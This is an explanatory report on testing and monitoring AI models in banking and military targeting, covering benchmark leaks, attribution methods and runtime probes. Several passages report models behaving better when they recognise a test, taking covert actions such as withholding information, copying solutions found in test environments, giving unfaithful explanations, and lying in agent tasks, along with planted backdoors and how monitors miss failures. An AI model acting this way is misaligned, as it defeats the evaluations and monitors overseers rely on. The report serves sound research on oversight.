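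OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's older models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many working repairs. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which is hard to avoid when the problems and their solutions are public.

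The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones its model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. A model that scored well above 84 per cent would have passed many tests that a correct solution could fail, which would be grounds for suspecting that it had memorised the expected code. The audit would also have missed most tests that accept wrong solutions, because these would mostly concern problems the model appeared to solve, which OpenAI did not examine. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

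OpenAI had urged developers to switch to a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but a later audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, estimated that about 30 per cent of that benchmark's tasks were broken as well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The models found these solutions in the test environment rather than memorising them beforehand. Leaked answers raise scores and bad marking lowers them, but the two errors do not cancel out, because one model may have seen more of the answers than another.

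In finance, training data can leak the answers to a test by including what the market later did. A bank that wants to know whether a language model can predict share prices may give it news from 2019 and compare its predictions with what happened next. If the model's training data ran to 2024, they included years of articles about those outcomes. Suppose the model has no forecasting skill but remembers whether the share rose or fell in a fifth of the cases, and guesses the rest, getting half of them right. It will be right 20 + 40 = 60 per cent of the time. A fund manager would regard that rate as excellent, but it would fall to about 50 per cent in real trading, where the model has no outcomes to remember.

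*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that language models could recall exact past values of major economic indicators, and that instructing a model to ignore everything after a given date did not stop it from using what it remembered. Hiding company names gave little protection, because the models could often work out the names from the context. Memory can also reduce back-test returns. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated by GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) found that removing company names from headlines made trading on the model's judgements more profitable, even for the period covered by its training data, and concluded that the model's general knowledge of a company interfered with its assessment of the news. An evaluator therefore cannot correct a back-test by subtracting a fixed amount for memory.

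Newer finance benchmarks avoid the problem by asking for analysis instead of predictions. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) sets models 21 tasks from private equity and investment banking, such as valuing a company or deciding the terms of a loan. The tasks take a professional 27 hours on average. For each one, the model receives a short request and about 19 files, some of which contradict one another. Experts wrote an average of 84 marking criteria per task, covering the final figures, whether the model found and used the relevant evidence, and whether that evidence justifies the model's assumptions.

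The best of 22 configurations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6 per cent of the criteria, but its lead over the next three was not statistically significant. Models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs. In one lending task, they used an incorrect earnings figure to work out how much a company could borrow. A test that marked only arithmetic would have missed this kind of error. In an acquisition task, a different closing date would have saved the buyer $1.25 million. Every attempt by the leading models missed the saving, although several had noticed that the buyer could choose the date.

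The 57.6 per cent is a score on individual criteria, not a success rate for whole tasks. As Hahn and colleagues acknowledge, one early mistake can cause a model to fail many later criteria, and a report that satisfies 90 per cent of them may still recommend the wrong price. The reference solutions record what experts would have advised, but no deal went ahead to test that advice. The benchmark also leaves out consumer credit scoring and fraud detection, which involve huge numbers of small decisions. With only 21 tasks, it could not establish a low failure rate even if a model satisfied every criterion.

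### Models that recognise a test

A language model can behave differently in a test if something in the input indicates that it is a test. Test questions tend to be tidier than real requests, with invented company names, convenient files and an obvious temptation to misbehave. Training data contain many published benchmarks and discussions of how researchers test AI. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". The term implies only that the model's outputs can depend on the difference, not that the model is conscious.

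*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The score is the probability of rating a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.83, and people reached 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of a model using software tools to carry out a task than on ordinary conversations.

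This measures whether a model can tell a test from real use when asked. It does not establish that models do so unprompted, or that they act on it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the missing evidence. The researchers studied covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user, and altered the reasoning that models write out before they answer. A model took fewer covert actions when the altered reasoning made it more aware that it was in a test, and more when it was made less aware. Tests for covert actions therefore understate how often the model would misbehave if it believed the situation was real.

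Their "unaware" condition was still an artificial test, so it does not give a rate for real use either. Covert action also differs from failures caused by a lack of skill. A model that lacks the skill to read a map will presumably misread it whether or not it recognises the test. The models in both studies are more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at spotting tests. Researchers can also check a model's activations, which may show signs that it recognises a test when its written reasoning does not.

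When a language model can tell that it is being tested, its test results put a weaker limit on how often it may fail in use. Suppose a model passes 3,000 out of 3,000 trials, but recognises 90% of them as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 are evidence about its behaviour in use, and they support a failure rate below 1 in 100, rather than below 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every trial, the results provide no evidence about the failures it can suppress.

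A single-purpose model such as a target recogniser receives no text that could indicate it is on a test range, but someone who helped train it may have planted a trigger, a rare input pattern that causes a chosen wrong answer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a trigger that no feasible amount of output testing will find.

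### What better tests repair

A model cannot answer questions from memory if they were written after its training data cutoff and kept secret. The evaluator has to keep replacing these questions, because a supplier that runs the model on its own servers sees every one, and developers who receive repeated scores can tune their models to the test. The answer key for a new question may also be wrong, and secret questions can still resemble a test, so the model may respond to them differently than it would in use.

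For market predictions, fresh data arrive slowly. Guessing whether the market will rise or fall would be right half the time. A model that is right 52 per cent of the time needs about 1,700 independent predictions to have even a 50 per cent chance of showing that it beats guessing, in a test at the usual 5 per cent error level. At one prediction per trading day, that takes almost seven years, by which time several newer models will have replaced it. Predicting many shares at once yields more data, but shares tend to move together, so the predictions are not independent. A bank can discard older market data to keep its tests relevant, but Cohen and colleagues note that this often leaves much less data for training.

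Stress tests check for shortcuts and underspecification, and D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds. The first compares results across subgroups of the ordinary test data, such as images taken at different angles. The second repeats the whole test under changed conditions, such as with a new sensor. The third changes one detail of a single input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. For example, a model should not reclassify a lorry as a launcher because the background is different. A developer who has trained several equally accurate models can use these tests to choose among them, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this need not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

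Stress tests reveal only the weaknesses that someone thought to test for. In the experiment with 50 image classifiers, those that did well on one kind of corruption did not reliably do well on another, so a classifier that copes with fog may still fail in smoke. Software can generate unusual inputs automatically, but the evidence that this helps is weak. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 papers on methods for testing deep-learning models, most of which generate new inputs. Every paper dealt inadequately with at least three of ten common flaws in experimental design. None checked whether retraining on the generated inputs made a model work better on data from a somewhat different source, which users need to know if they face distribution shift.

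Staged field trials add real sensors, operators and time pressure. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that in a 2025 US Air Force exercise called DASH-2, human staff produced three plans for attacking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Speed is easy to measure in such a trial, but the quality of a plan is harder to judge because nobody carries it out. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the exercises showed the tools can still propose bad or nonsensical options. The organisers of a trial choose the scenarios, can run only a few repetitions, and have to imitate the enemy. A language model may also detect from the briefing documents that it is in an exercise.

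A rapid adoption schedule may not leave time for trials of this kind. The Pentagon set July 2026 as the deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed this deadline, and they argue that the demonstrations should have provided evidence from near-operational settings. They also call the practice of "test now, deploy forever" obsolete for generative models.

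An evaluator can avoid most of the artificiality of a test by using real traffic. The model processes the same applications or images as the existing system, but nobody acts on its outputs until their accuracy is known. The inputs then match current use and give a language model few signs that it is being tested. However, the right answers can be hard to obtain. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Statisticians can estimate these missing outcomes, using methods called reject inference, but the estimates rest on further assumptions. An armed force in peacetime has no wartime traffic, and once war begins the enemy will adapt to whatever the recogniser does well.

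Real traffic also shows only present conditions, so the Bank of England concluded from its pandemic survey that banks needed more continuous monitoring and validation in place of one-off tests. Monitoring can also produce errors, especially if the model adjusts automatically to recent data. In summer 2025, Upstart's model detected signs of economic stress and approved fewer loans. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9 to 20.6 per cent, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). The signals then returned to normal. Girouard admitted that the model had been "overreacting", and the company's chief technology officer attributed this partly to sampling variance, the random variation in a limited amount of data. A lender that waits for more data before adjusting its model will make fewer such mistakes, but it will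 keep making bad loans for longer in a real downturn.

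## Explaining decisions by their inputs

Input attribution divides the credit for one output among the parts of the input, such as the regions of a radar image or the entries on a loan application. A lender that must by law give reasons for refusing a loan can use this breakdown. Input attribution can also expose a shortcut, such as a radar recogniser's reliance on the ground around a vehicle, without new test images.

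Some attribution methods need only the model's outputs. They change or remove part of the input, run the model again and record how the score changes. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) reports that researchers on credit scoring mostly study two methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for cases similar to the one in question. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide credit for a result among its contributors.

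Other methods need gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each input number would change the score. Software computes them by working backwards from the output through the layers, so the evaluator must have access to the model's internals. For an image, the result is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the score. One version of SHAP, Kernel SHAP, uses only the model's outputs, while another, DeepLift SHAP, works backwards through the network.

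### Shapley values by hand

Suppose a recogniser's score for the correct vehicle depends on three parts of a radar image: the target, its shadow, and the clutter (the echo from the surrounding ground). An evaluator runs the network on all eight combinations of these parts, blanking out the rest of the image each time. In this invented example, the blank image scores 0, the target alone 4, the shadow alone 1 and the clutter alone 3. Target and shadow together score 6, target and clutter 8, shadow and clutter 4, and the whole image 10.

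Clutter adds 3 points to a blank image but 4 to an image that already shows the target. The Shapley value averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could appear:

| Order of adding the parts | Target adds | Shadow adds | Clutter adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, shadow, clutter | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Target, clutter, shadow | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shadow, target, clutter | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Shadow, clutter, target | 6 | 1 | 3 |
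| Clutter, target, shadow | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Clutter, shadow, target | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The three averages add up to the full score of 10, and clutter receives 35 per cent of the credit. For n parts, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the score when only the parts in the set S are present, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out part i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. For clutter, the formula gives 3/3 + (8 − 4)/6 + (4 − 1)/6 + (10 − 6)/3 = 3.5, as in the table.

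The number of combinations doubles with each extra part. A loan file with 87 entries has about 10²⁶, so SHAP software has to approximate.

The evaluator must also choose a baseline, which is the replacement for a missing part, and this choice can change the answer completely. Suppose a credit model adds one point for every £1,000 of income. For an applicant who earns £30,000, income contributes 30 points against a baseline of zero, none against an average income of £30,000, and minus 10 against an average of £40,000.

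### Radar networks that used the background

In the 1990s, Sandia National Laboratory collected MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Li, Yang and colleagues trained eight networks on MSTAR for *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023). They used Shapley values to divide the credit for correct recognition during training among the target, its shadow and the clutter.

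| Network | Test accuracy | Clutter | Target | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtTiny | 98.19% | 49.69% | 27.35% | 22.96% |
| ResNet50 | 98.00% | 37.80% | 36.46% | 25.74% |
| AM-CNN | 97.17% | 27.08% | 53.23% | 19.69% |
| MVGGNet | 95.83% | 34.21% | 33.02% | 32.77% |
| ResNet34 | 95.81% | 39.39% | 34.53% | 26.08% |
| A-ConvNet | 95.70% | 35.91% | 44.52% | 19.57% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 93.06% | 33.29% | 38.16% | 28.55% |
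| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.83% | 31.03% | 40.79% | 28.18% |

ConvNeXtTiny, the most accurate network, gave clutter nearly twice as much credit as the target vehicle. Four of the eight networks gave clutter more credit than the target. Accuracy did not predict the clutter share, since AM-CNN was only one point less accurate than ConvNeXtTiny but had the smallest share. These shares describe how a network's score divides among parts of the image, so they do not mean that ConvNeXtTiny would get half its answers wrong over different ground.

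The test set could not reveal the problem because the coincidence that caused it was in both the training and test images. Both sets showed similar scenes of flat grassland, and the radar's downward angle differed by only two degrees between them. The contrast between vehicle and ground also varied by vehicle type in nearly the same pattern in both sets. In A-ConvNet, the vehicle had a negative Shapley value for the four types with the lowest contrast, which means that blanking it out tended to help.

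To find out whether brightness was the cue, Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter in each image so that the contrast no longer depended on the vehicle type. They chose the contrast at random, for example making the vehicle between 3.5 and 5 times as bright as the ground. The credit assigned to the clutter fell, but the larger networks still relied on it. Rescaling leaves the texture of the ground intact, and they conclude that these networks had memorised the texture too.

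The baseline mattered here as well. Earlier researchers had filled the removed areas with zeros, but a radar shadow is already almost black, so replacing it with zeros changes the image little and makes the shadow seem unimportant. Li and colleagues used faint random noise instead, and a different fill could have changed their percentages. The outlines separating vehicle from ground came from computer models and did not always match the images, so some of the influence attributed to clutter may come from the edges of vehicles.

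*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a later study, confirms the background effect without using attribution. Shaya trained separate copies of a related network, ConvNeXt-Small, on whole images, on images with the vehicle blanked out, and on the vehicle alone. He repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes.

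| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In familiar scenes the background alone is enough to identify most vehicles. In new scenes, networks trained without the background scored eight points higher, so the background does harm there. These networks still recognised fewer than a third of the vehicles, so removing the background did not make them reliable. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, which its developers had pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images. It equalled ConvNeXt-Small on whole MSTAR images but reached 79.2 per cent with the vehicle removed. Shaya's study is a single-author preprint, though each result averages three training runs.

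Shaya's experiment measures how much information the background contains, whereas Li and colleagues estimated how much of it a network trained on whole images uses. Researchers first found the problem through output tests. Shaya cites papers from 2004 and 2005 showing that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting the clutter. Attribution then let researchers compare how much particular trained networks depended on the clutter, without retraining them.

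### Similar predictions, different explanations

A validator at a bank might use attributions to check that a credit model relies on sensible inputs. In a Bank of England staff working paper, *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) examined whether such a check would give the same result if the bank trained the model again. They trained many networks on the same records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, 22 per cent of whom defaulted. They varied the random starting values, the number of units, the length and speed of training, and the training algorithm, then explained each network's predictions with DeepLift SHAP.

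For every pair of networks, the researchers calculated the average absolute difference D between their predictions, and did the same for their Shapley values. They converted each difference into a similarity score:

similarity = 100 × (D_max − D) / (D_max − D_min)

The most similar pair scores 100 and the least similar pair scores 0. After allowing for differences in settings, the average was 74 for predictions and 53 for explanations. But the researchers scaled the two measures separately, so these averages are not directly comparable. For example, one pair with very different predictions would raise the prediction score for every other pair. Changing the random starting values lowered the similarity of predictions more (by 8.3 points) than that of explanations (by 3.9).

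The ranking of inputs is better evidence of instability. Among networks with similar accuracy, the customer's latest repayment status was the most important input in 34 per cent and the least important in another 34 per cent. The customer's sex was the most important in 9 per cent (about 12 per cent in another passage of the paper). Some inputs raised the predicted risk in one network and lowered it in another. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for credit scoring, gave stable explanations whichever procedure the researchers used to fit it.

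These networks had not learned much, however. They were right about 78 to 80 per cent of the time, and always predicting repayment would have been right 78 per cent of the time. A more accurate model might have had more stable explanations.

Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second experiment, on the daily share returns of 75 large British companies from 2001 to 2019. They tested two kinds of network designed for sequences, LSTMs and GRUs, before and during the financial crisis of 2007–08. Changing the random starting values lowered the similarity of explanations by 6 to 8 points and the similarity of predictions by only 1 to 4.

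The experiment cannot show whether the instability comes from the networks or from SHAP, which only approximates Shapley values. If the networks follow different rules, each explanation may be correct for its own network. This would be the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found in image classifiers, and a validator would have to repeat the analysis after every retraining. If SHAP is the cause, the explanation may not be correct even for the network it describes. In either case, as Kumar and colleagues warn, a developer could train several equally accurate networks and submit the one whose explanation the bank's reviewers would like best.

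### Do attributions describe the model?

An explanation can look convincing without depending on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its saliency maps should differ from those of the trained network. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and contains no trained model.

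Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual image. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, its map still showed the outline of a bird, but the pattern of positive and negative credit no longer matched the original. An analyst judging by eye could have mistaken such a map for a valid explanation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images may have caused some of these failures. If a picture contains one centred object, an untrained network's map and a correct map may both highlight it. They built pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the answer. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and its maps differed clearly from those of an untrained network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*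 (2021) found that the output of DeepLift SHAP, the method in the Bank of England study, also changes when the weights are randomised. This check rules out only the worst methods, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

A stricter check is to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, added up the effects that an explanation assigns to the inputs and compared the totals with the model's predictions for new cases. In real data, where inputs tend to be related, SHAP reproduced the predictions better than the other methods they tried. They also deliberately damaged explanations and found that some widely used quality measures gave the damaged versions higher scores than the originals. A bank that relied on one of those measures could approve a wrong explanation.

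SHAP values can also mislead when inputs are related. If income and loan size rise together, a model can use either. Schwartz and colleagues note that SHAP may split the credit between two such inputs or give one a positive value and the other a negative one. A reader could then dismiss an input that matters.

A developer can also deliberately make an explanation method give misleading results. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) describes an attack on explanations of a classifier whose only important input was race. After the attack, race disappeared from the LIME explanations and became much less prominent in the SHAP ones. In *SHLIME* (2025), Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues replicated the experiment and report that some combinations of the two methods detect hidden bias substantially better. A supplier's explanation that shows no problems is therefore weak evidence if the supplier had a reason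 to hide something.

### Models that people can read directly

A bank can avoid these problems by using a model that needs no separate explanation. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns one curve for each input and adds up their values:

log-odds of default = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

The curves are the model itself, not an approximation of it, so a validator can plot all of them and see exactly what each input contributes. Some versions of the model add terms for pairs of inputs.

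Schwartz and colleagues compared an EBM with logistic regression and XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program whose many decision trees are hard to interpret, on loans from the American platform Lending Club. They trained the models on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on loans issued from August 2015 to December 2018. They measured how often each model ranked a defaulter as riskier than a borrower who repaid, where guessing would score 0.5. The EBM scored 0.674, XGBoost 0.669 and logistic regression 0.665. The EBM was therefore not measurably worse than XGBoost, although the researchers did not tune the models extensively and none of the three predicted default well.

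The comparison did not include a deep network, which would probably have done no better than XGBoost on this kind of data. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports similarly small differences on 40 tabular datasets, which were not specifically about credit. The EBM averaged 0.919 and XGBoost 0.917 on the same kind of measure. On the 24 real-world datasets, the boosting program LightGBM led the EBM by about 0.001. Two simpler, more compact models scored between 0.006 and 0.014 below the leaders.

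Even a readable model can contain rules that make no sense. In Lending Club's data, one paired term implied that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans. The validator could see this in a plot and remove the term. Adding nine paired terms improved the results by at most 0.4 per cent, so a bank would lose little by leaving them all out. This approach is much harder to apply to radar images, because a single pixel has no fixed meaning to plot as a curve.

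### Whether explanations help people find faults

Attribution can find a fault that researchers have planted. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to speech recordings so that a network would learn to identify emotions from them. The attribution method scored 0.92 at picking out the coughs, on the same kind of ranking measure as the credit models. But Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, report that conventional methods missed shortcuts based on small patches in images. Tracing errors back to regions of particular training images exposed these shortcuts, but this requires the training data as well as the model.

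These experiments measure how well the method identifies a known fault, but not how well a person using it would find an unknown one. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Credit where credit is due* (2025) asked members of the public to spot errors in algorithm-assisted credit decisions. Some errors came from incorrect data about the applicant and others from the algorithm's logic. According to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by the Australian finance industry body AFIA, a list of the data used made it harder for participants to notice incorrect data but easier to challenge faulty logic. Professional validators have more training and time, so the result may not apply to them.

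Users need no special access to ask a language model to explain its answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that such explanations help people predict how a model will answer related questions. It also documents explanations that cite a factor with no influence on the answer or omit one that changed it. In one case, GPT-5.2's explanation stated a general preference for staying on course over swerving, but its answer to a closely related question went against that preference. An analyst who asks a model why it ranked a target first should therefore treat the reply as a claim to test, for example by changing the factor it cites and asking for the ranking again.

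Someone also has to judge whether an unexpected attribution indicates a fault. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that unusual model behaviour may be valid but rare, so experts often have to inspect the cases by hand. In a radar image, for example, an attribution to the dark area behind a vehicle may look like a mistake, but that area is the vehicle's shadow, which carries information about its shape.

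## Monitoring a model's internal states while it runs

Testing before deployment can estimate how often a model will fail, but it cannot identify which of today's outputs are wrong. A runtime monitor is meant to identify them by scoring each output as the model produces it, so that the system can hold back any output with a suspicious score before anyone acts on it.

The monitors that need the least computation use only the model's output scores. One measure is the score of the chosen answer. Another is entropy, which is low when one answer has nearly all of the total score and high when several answers share it. High confidence can be misleading, as it was with the Air Force recogniser described earlier. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that found both measures unreliable. Software can also ask a language model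 the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and measure how widely they spread across the groups. This measure, called semantic entropy, can detect guesses that vary, but not a mistake that the model repeats every time.

Other monitors detect unfamiliar inputs by comparing each input, or the activations it produces, with the training data or its activations. They could flag an image from a new sensor, for example. But unfamiliarity does not reliably predict error. A recogniser may correctly identify a tank in a new landscape and misclassify a decoy that looks just like the tanks in its training images.

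Unlike these two kinds of monitor, a probe has to be trained on examples of the model's failures, but it can use information in the activations that is missing from the output scores.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. For a radar target recogniser, the property might be whether an identification is wrong. Developers run the recogniser on images for which they know whether its answer is right, and record the activations at a chosen layer. They often try several layers and keep the one that works best.

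If h is the list of activations, training software then finds a list of weights w and a constant b that best separate the wrong answers from the right ones:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The total w·h + b is the same kind of weighted sum that each unit in the network computes, and the sigmoid function converts it into p, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer has three activations, h = (0.4, 0, 1.2), with weights w = (2, −1, 1.5) and b = −2. The total is 0.8 + 0 + 1.8 − 2 = 0.6, and p is about 0.65. A real layer has thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same.

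The developers next use a separate set of labelled cases to choose a threshold. The system would flag this output at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. A lower threshold catches more failures but also flags more good outputs. Finally, the developers decide whether the system should block a flagged output, defer to a slower and more accurate model, send the output to a person, or switch to a simpler fallback system.

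A probe like this needs almost no extra computation, because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of a mid-sized language model needs a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). Even a small separate language model would need about 8 billion operations per token. However, only someone with access to the activations can run the probe, and in practice that is often the supplier.

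### Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

Suppose a model makes 1 million decisions and 1,000 of them are failures. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other decisions.

| | Failures | Good outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

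Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, or 8.3 per cent, are real. Good outputs outnumber failures by 999 to 1, so most alarms are false even if the monitor wrongly flags only a small share of good outputs. For half of the alarms to be real, it would have to flag only about 0.09 per cent of good outputs. The same monitor would look better on a less reliable model, because nearly 48 per cent of the alarms would be real if the model failed once in 100 decisions.

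In fraud review, the million decisions might be one day's card payments. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, the bank needs 1,815 hours of work a day, or about 227 people on eight-hour shifts. They would spend 1,665 of those hours reviewing correct decisions. A bank that could not afford this would have to raise the threshold and miss more failures, or use a second automatic check.

A targeting staff handles fewer cases. With 1,000 proposed targets and the same rates, it would receive about 11 alarms, of which at most one would probably be real. Staff could manage 11 checks, but each could require fresh imagery or another source of intelligence while commanders wait. An analyst who has just dismissed ten false alarms may also dismiss the real one. If 50 of the 1,000 targets were wrong, about 45 of 55 alarms would be real, but the monitor would miss the other five wrong targets,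 and staff might examine those less carefully than they would have without a monitor.

Researchers often report how well a monitor ranks failures above good outputs, using the same measure as for the credit models described earlier. A monitor can score well on this measure and still miss many failures when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements by AI agents (language models that use software tools) working under pressure. The probe scored 0.979 out of a possible 1. But when its threshold was set to flag 2 per cent of neutral steps, it caught only 56.8 per cent of the false statements, and at 1 per cent it caught 18.9 per cent. At the 1 per cent setting, if 1,000 outputs in a million were failures, fewer than 2 per cent of alarms would be correct.

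### Error monitors for image and tabular networks

Pinconschi and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of two monitors for conventional neural networks, SelfChecker and DeepInfer, and compared them with a third tool, Prophecy. SelfChecker records which activations each class of input usually produces at each layer, and raises an alarm if most of its selected layers point to a different class from the network's final answer. DeepInfer works backwards from the output to calculate conditions that the input should meet. Prophecy learns rules that separate the activations that occur with right answers from those that occur with wrong ones, then combines the results from different layers by vote.

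The clearest result comes from a test of SelfChecker on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The network it monitored got 1,955 of 10,000 test images wrong. SelfChecker flagged 64 per cent of those errors and 3 per cent of the correct answers, close to the figures its developers had published. About 84 per cent of its alarms were for real errors, but that share was high only because the network was wrong so often. If the network made one error in 1,000, with the same flagging rates, about 2 per cent of alarms would be for real errors.

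The researchers also ran all three tools on 29 small networks for bank marketing, German credit, house prices and diabetes. They scored each tool on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means its alarms were no better than random. DeepInfer averaged 0.41, SelfChecker 0.33 and Prophecy 0.31. On one credit network, SelfChecker caught none of the 33 errors and flagged 10 correct answers.

The averages are weak evidence for choosing between the tools. One bank-marketing network was wrong about 202 of 1,058 test customers, but the published results for DeepInfer, SelfChecker and Prophecy imply that it made 648, 538 and 232 errors. The researchers could reproduce DeepInfer's original figures for house prices and diabetes, but not for the two banking datasets. They also tested the tools only on data similar to the training data, so the results do not show whether a monitor would help after a distribution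 shift. They point out that monitors built from a network's training data apply mainly to inputs of the same kind.

### Probes for invented facts

Language models sometimes invent names, dates and references. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag these as the model writes them. They had several models write long, detailed answers, and a Claude model with web search labelled each name, date or citation as supported or not. A person who checked a sample of 50 labels agreed with 84 per cent of them. In a separate check, the labelling system found 81 per cent of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged items.

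The researchers set each monitor to flag 10 per cent of the genuine items and measured how many invented ones it caught. For Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the results were:

| Test data | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| Mathematics problems | 40% | 69% | 65% |

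The probes were trained without any answers from the medical and mathematics sets, but did about as well on them as on material like their training data. For the last column, the researchers also trained small additions to the language model. Unlike a simple probe, these can change the model's answers.

Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that the probes are not accurate enough for high-stakes use. They had the model decline to answer whenever the probe gave a high score, which meaningfully reduced false answers but also removed about half of the correct ones. The probes also target invented items, so they can miss a false statement about real ones, such as one that pairs the right commander with the wrong unit.

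The advantage of probes over confidence scores depends on the task. On short trivia questions, entropy ranked the answers of a smaller Llama model better than the simple probe did (0.94 against 0.92). *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that confidence measures outperformed probes in every model tested with more than 410 million adjustable values. The largest had 7 billion, far fewer than the 70 billion in Llama-3.3-70B. Even a less accurate probe can give a warning before the model produces its first word, when no output scores are available.

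Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model could also detect invented content in another model's text, with only a small loss of accuracy. A bank or an armed force without access to its supplier's model could therefore run that model's output through an open model and apply a probe there. This would monitor the open model's response to the text, so it would miss any information that exists only inside the original model.

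### Probes for lies

A false statement is more dangerous if the model could have given the right answer. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect deception from the activations of a model that they had prompted to be honest or dishonest. They reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers while flagging 1 per cent of honest ones, and that it had some success on data unlike its training data. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) repeated the work at the British government's AI Security Institute and found an error in the code that set the threshold for flagging an answer. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive answers.

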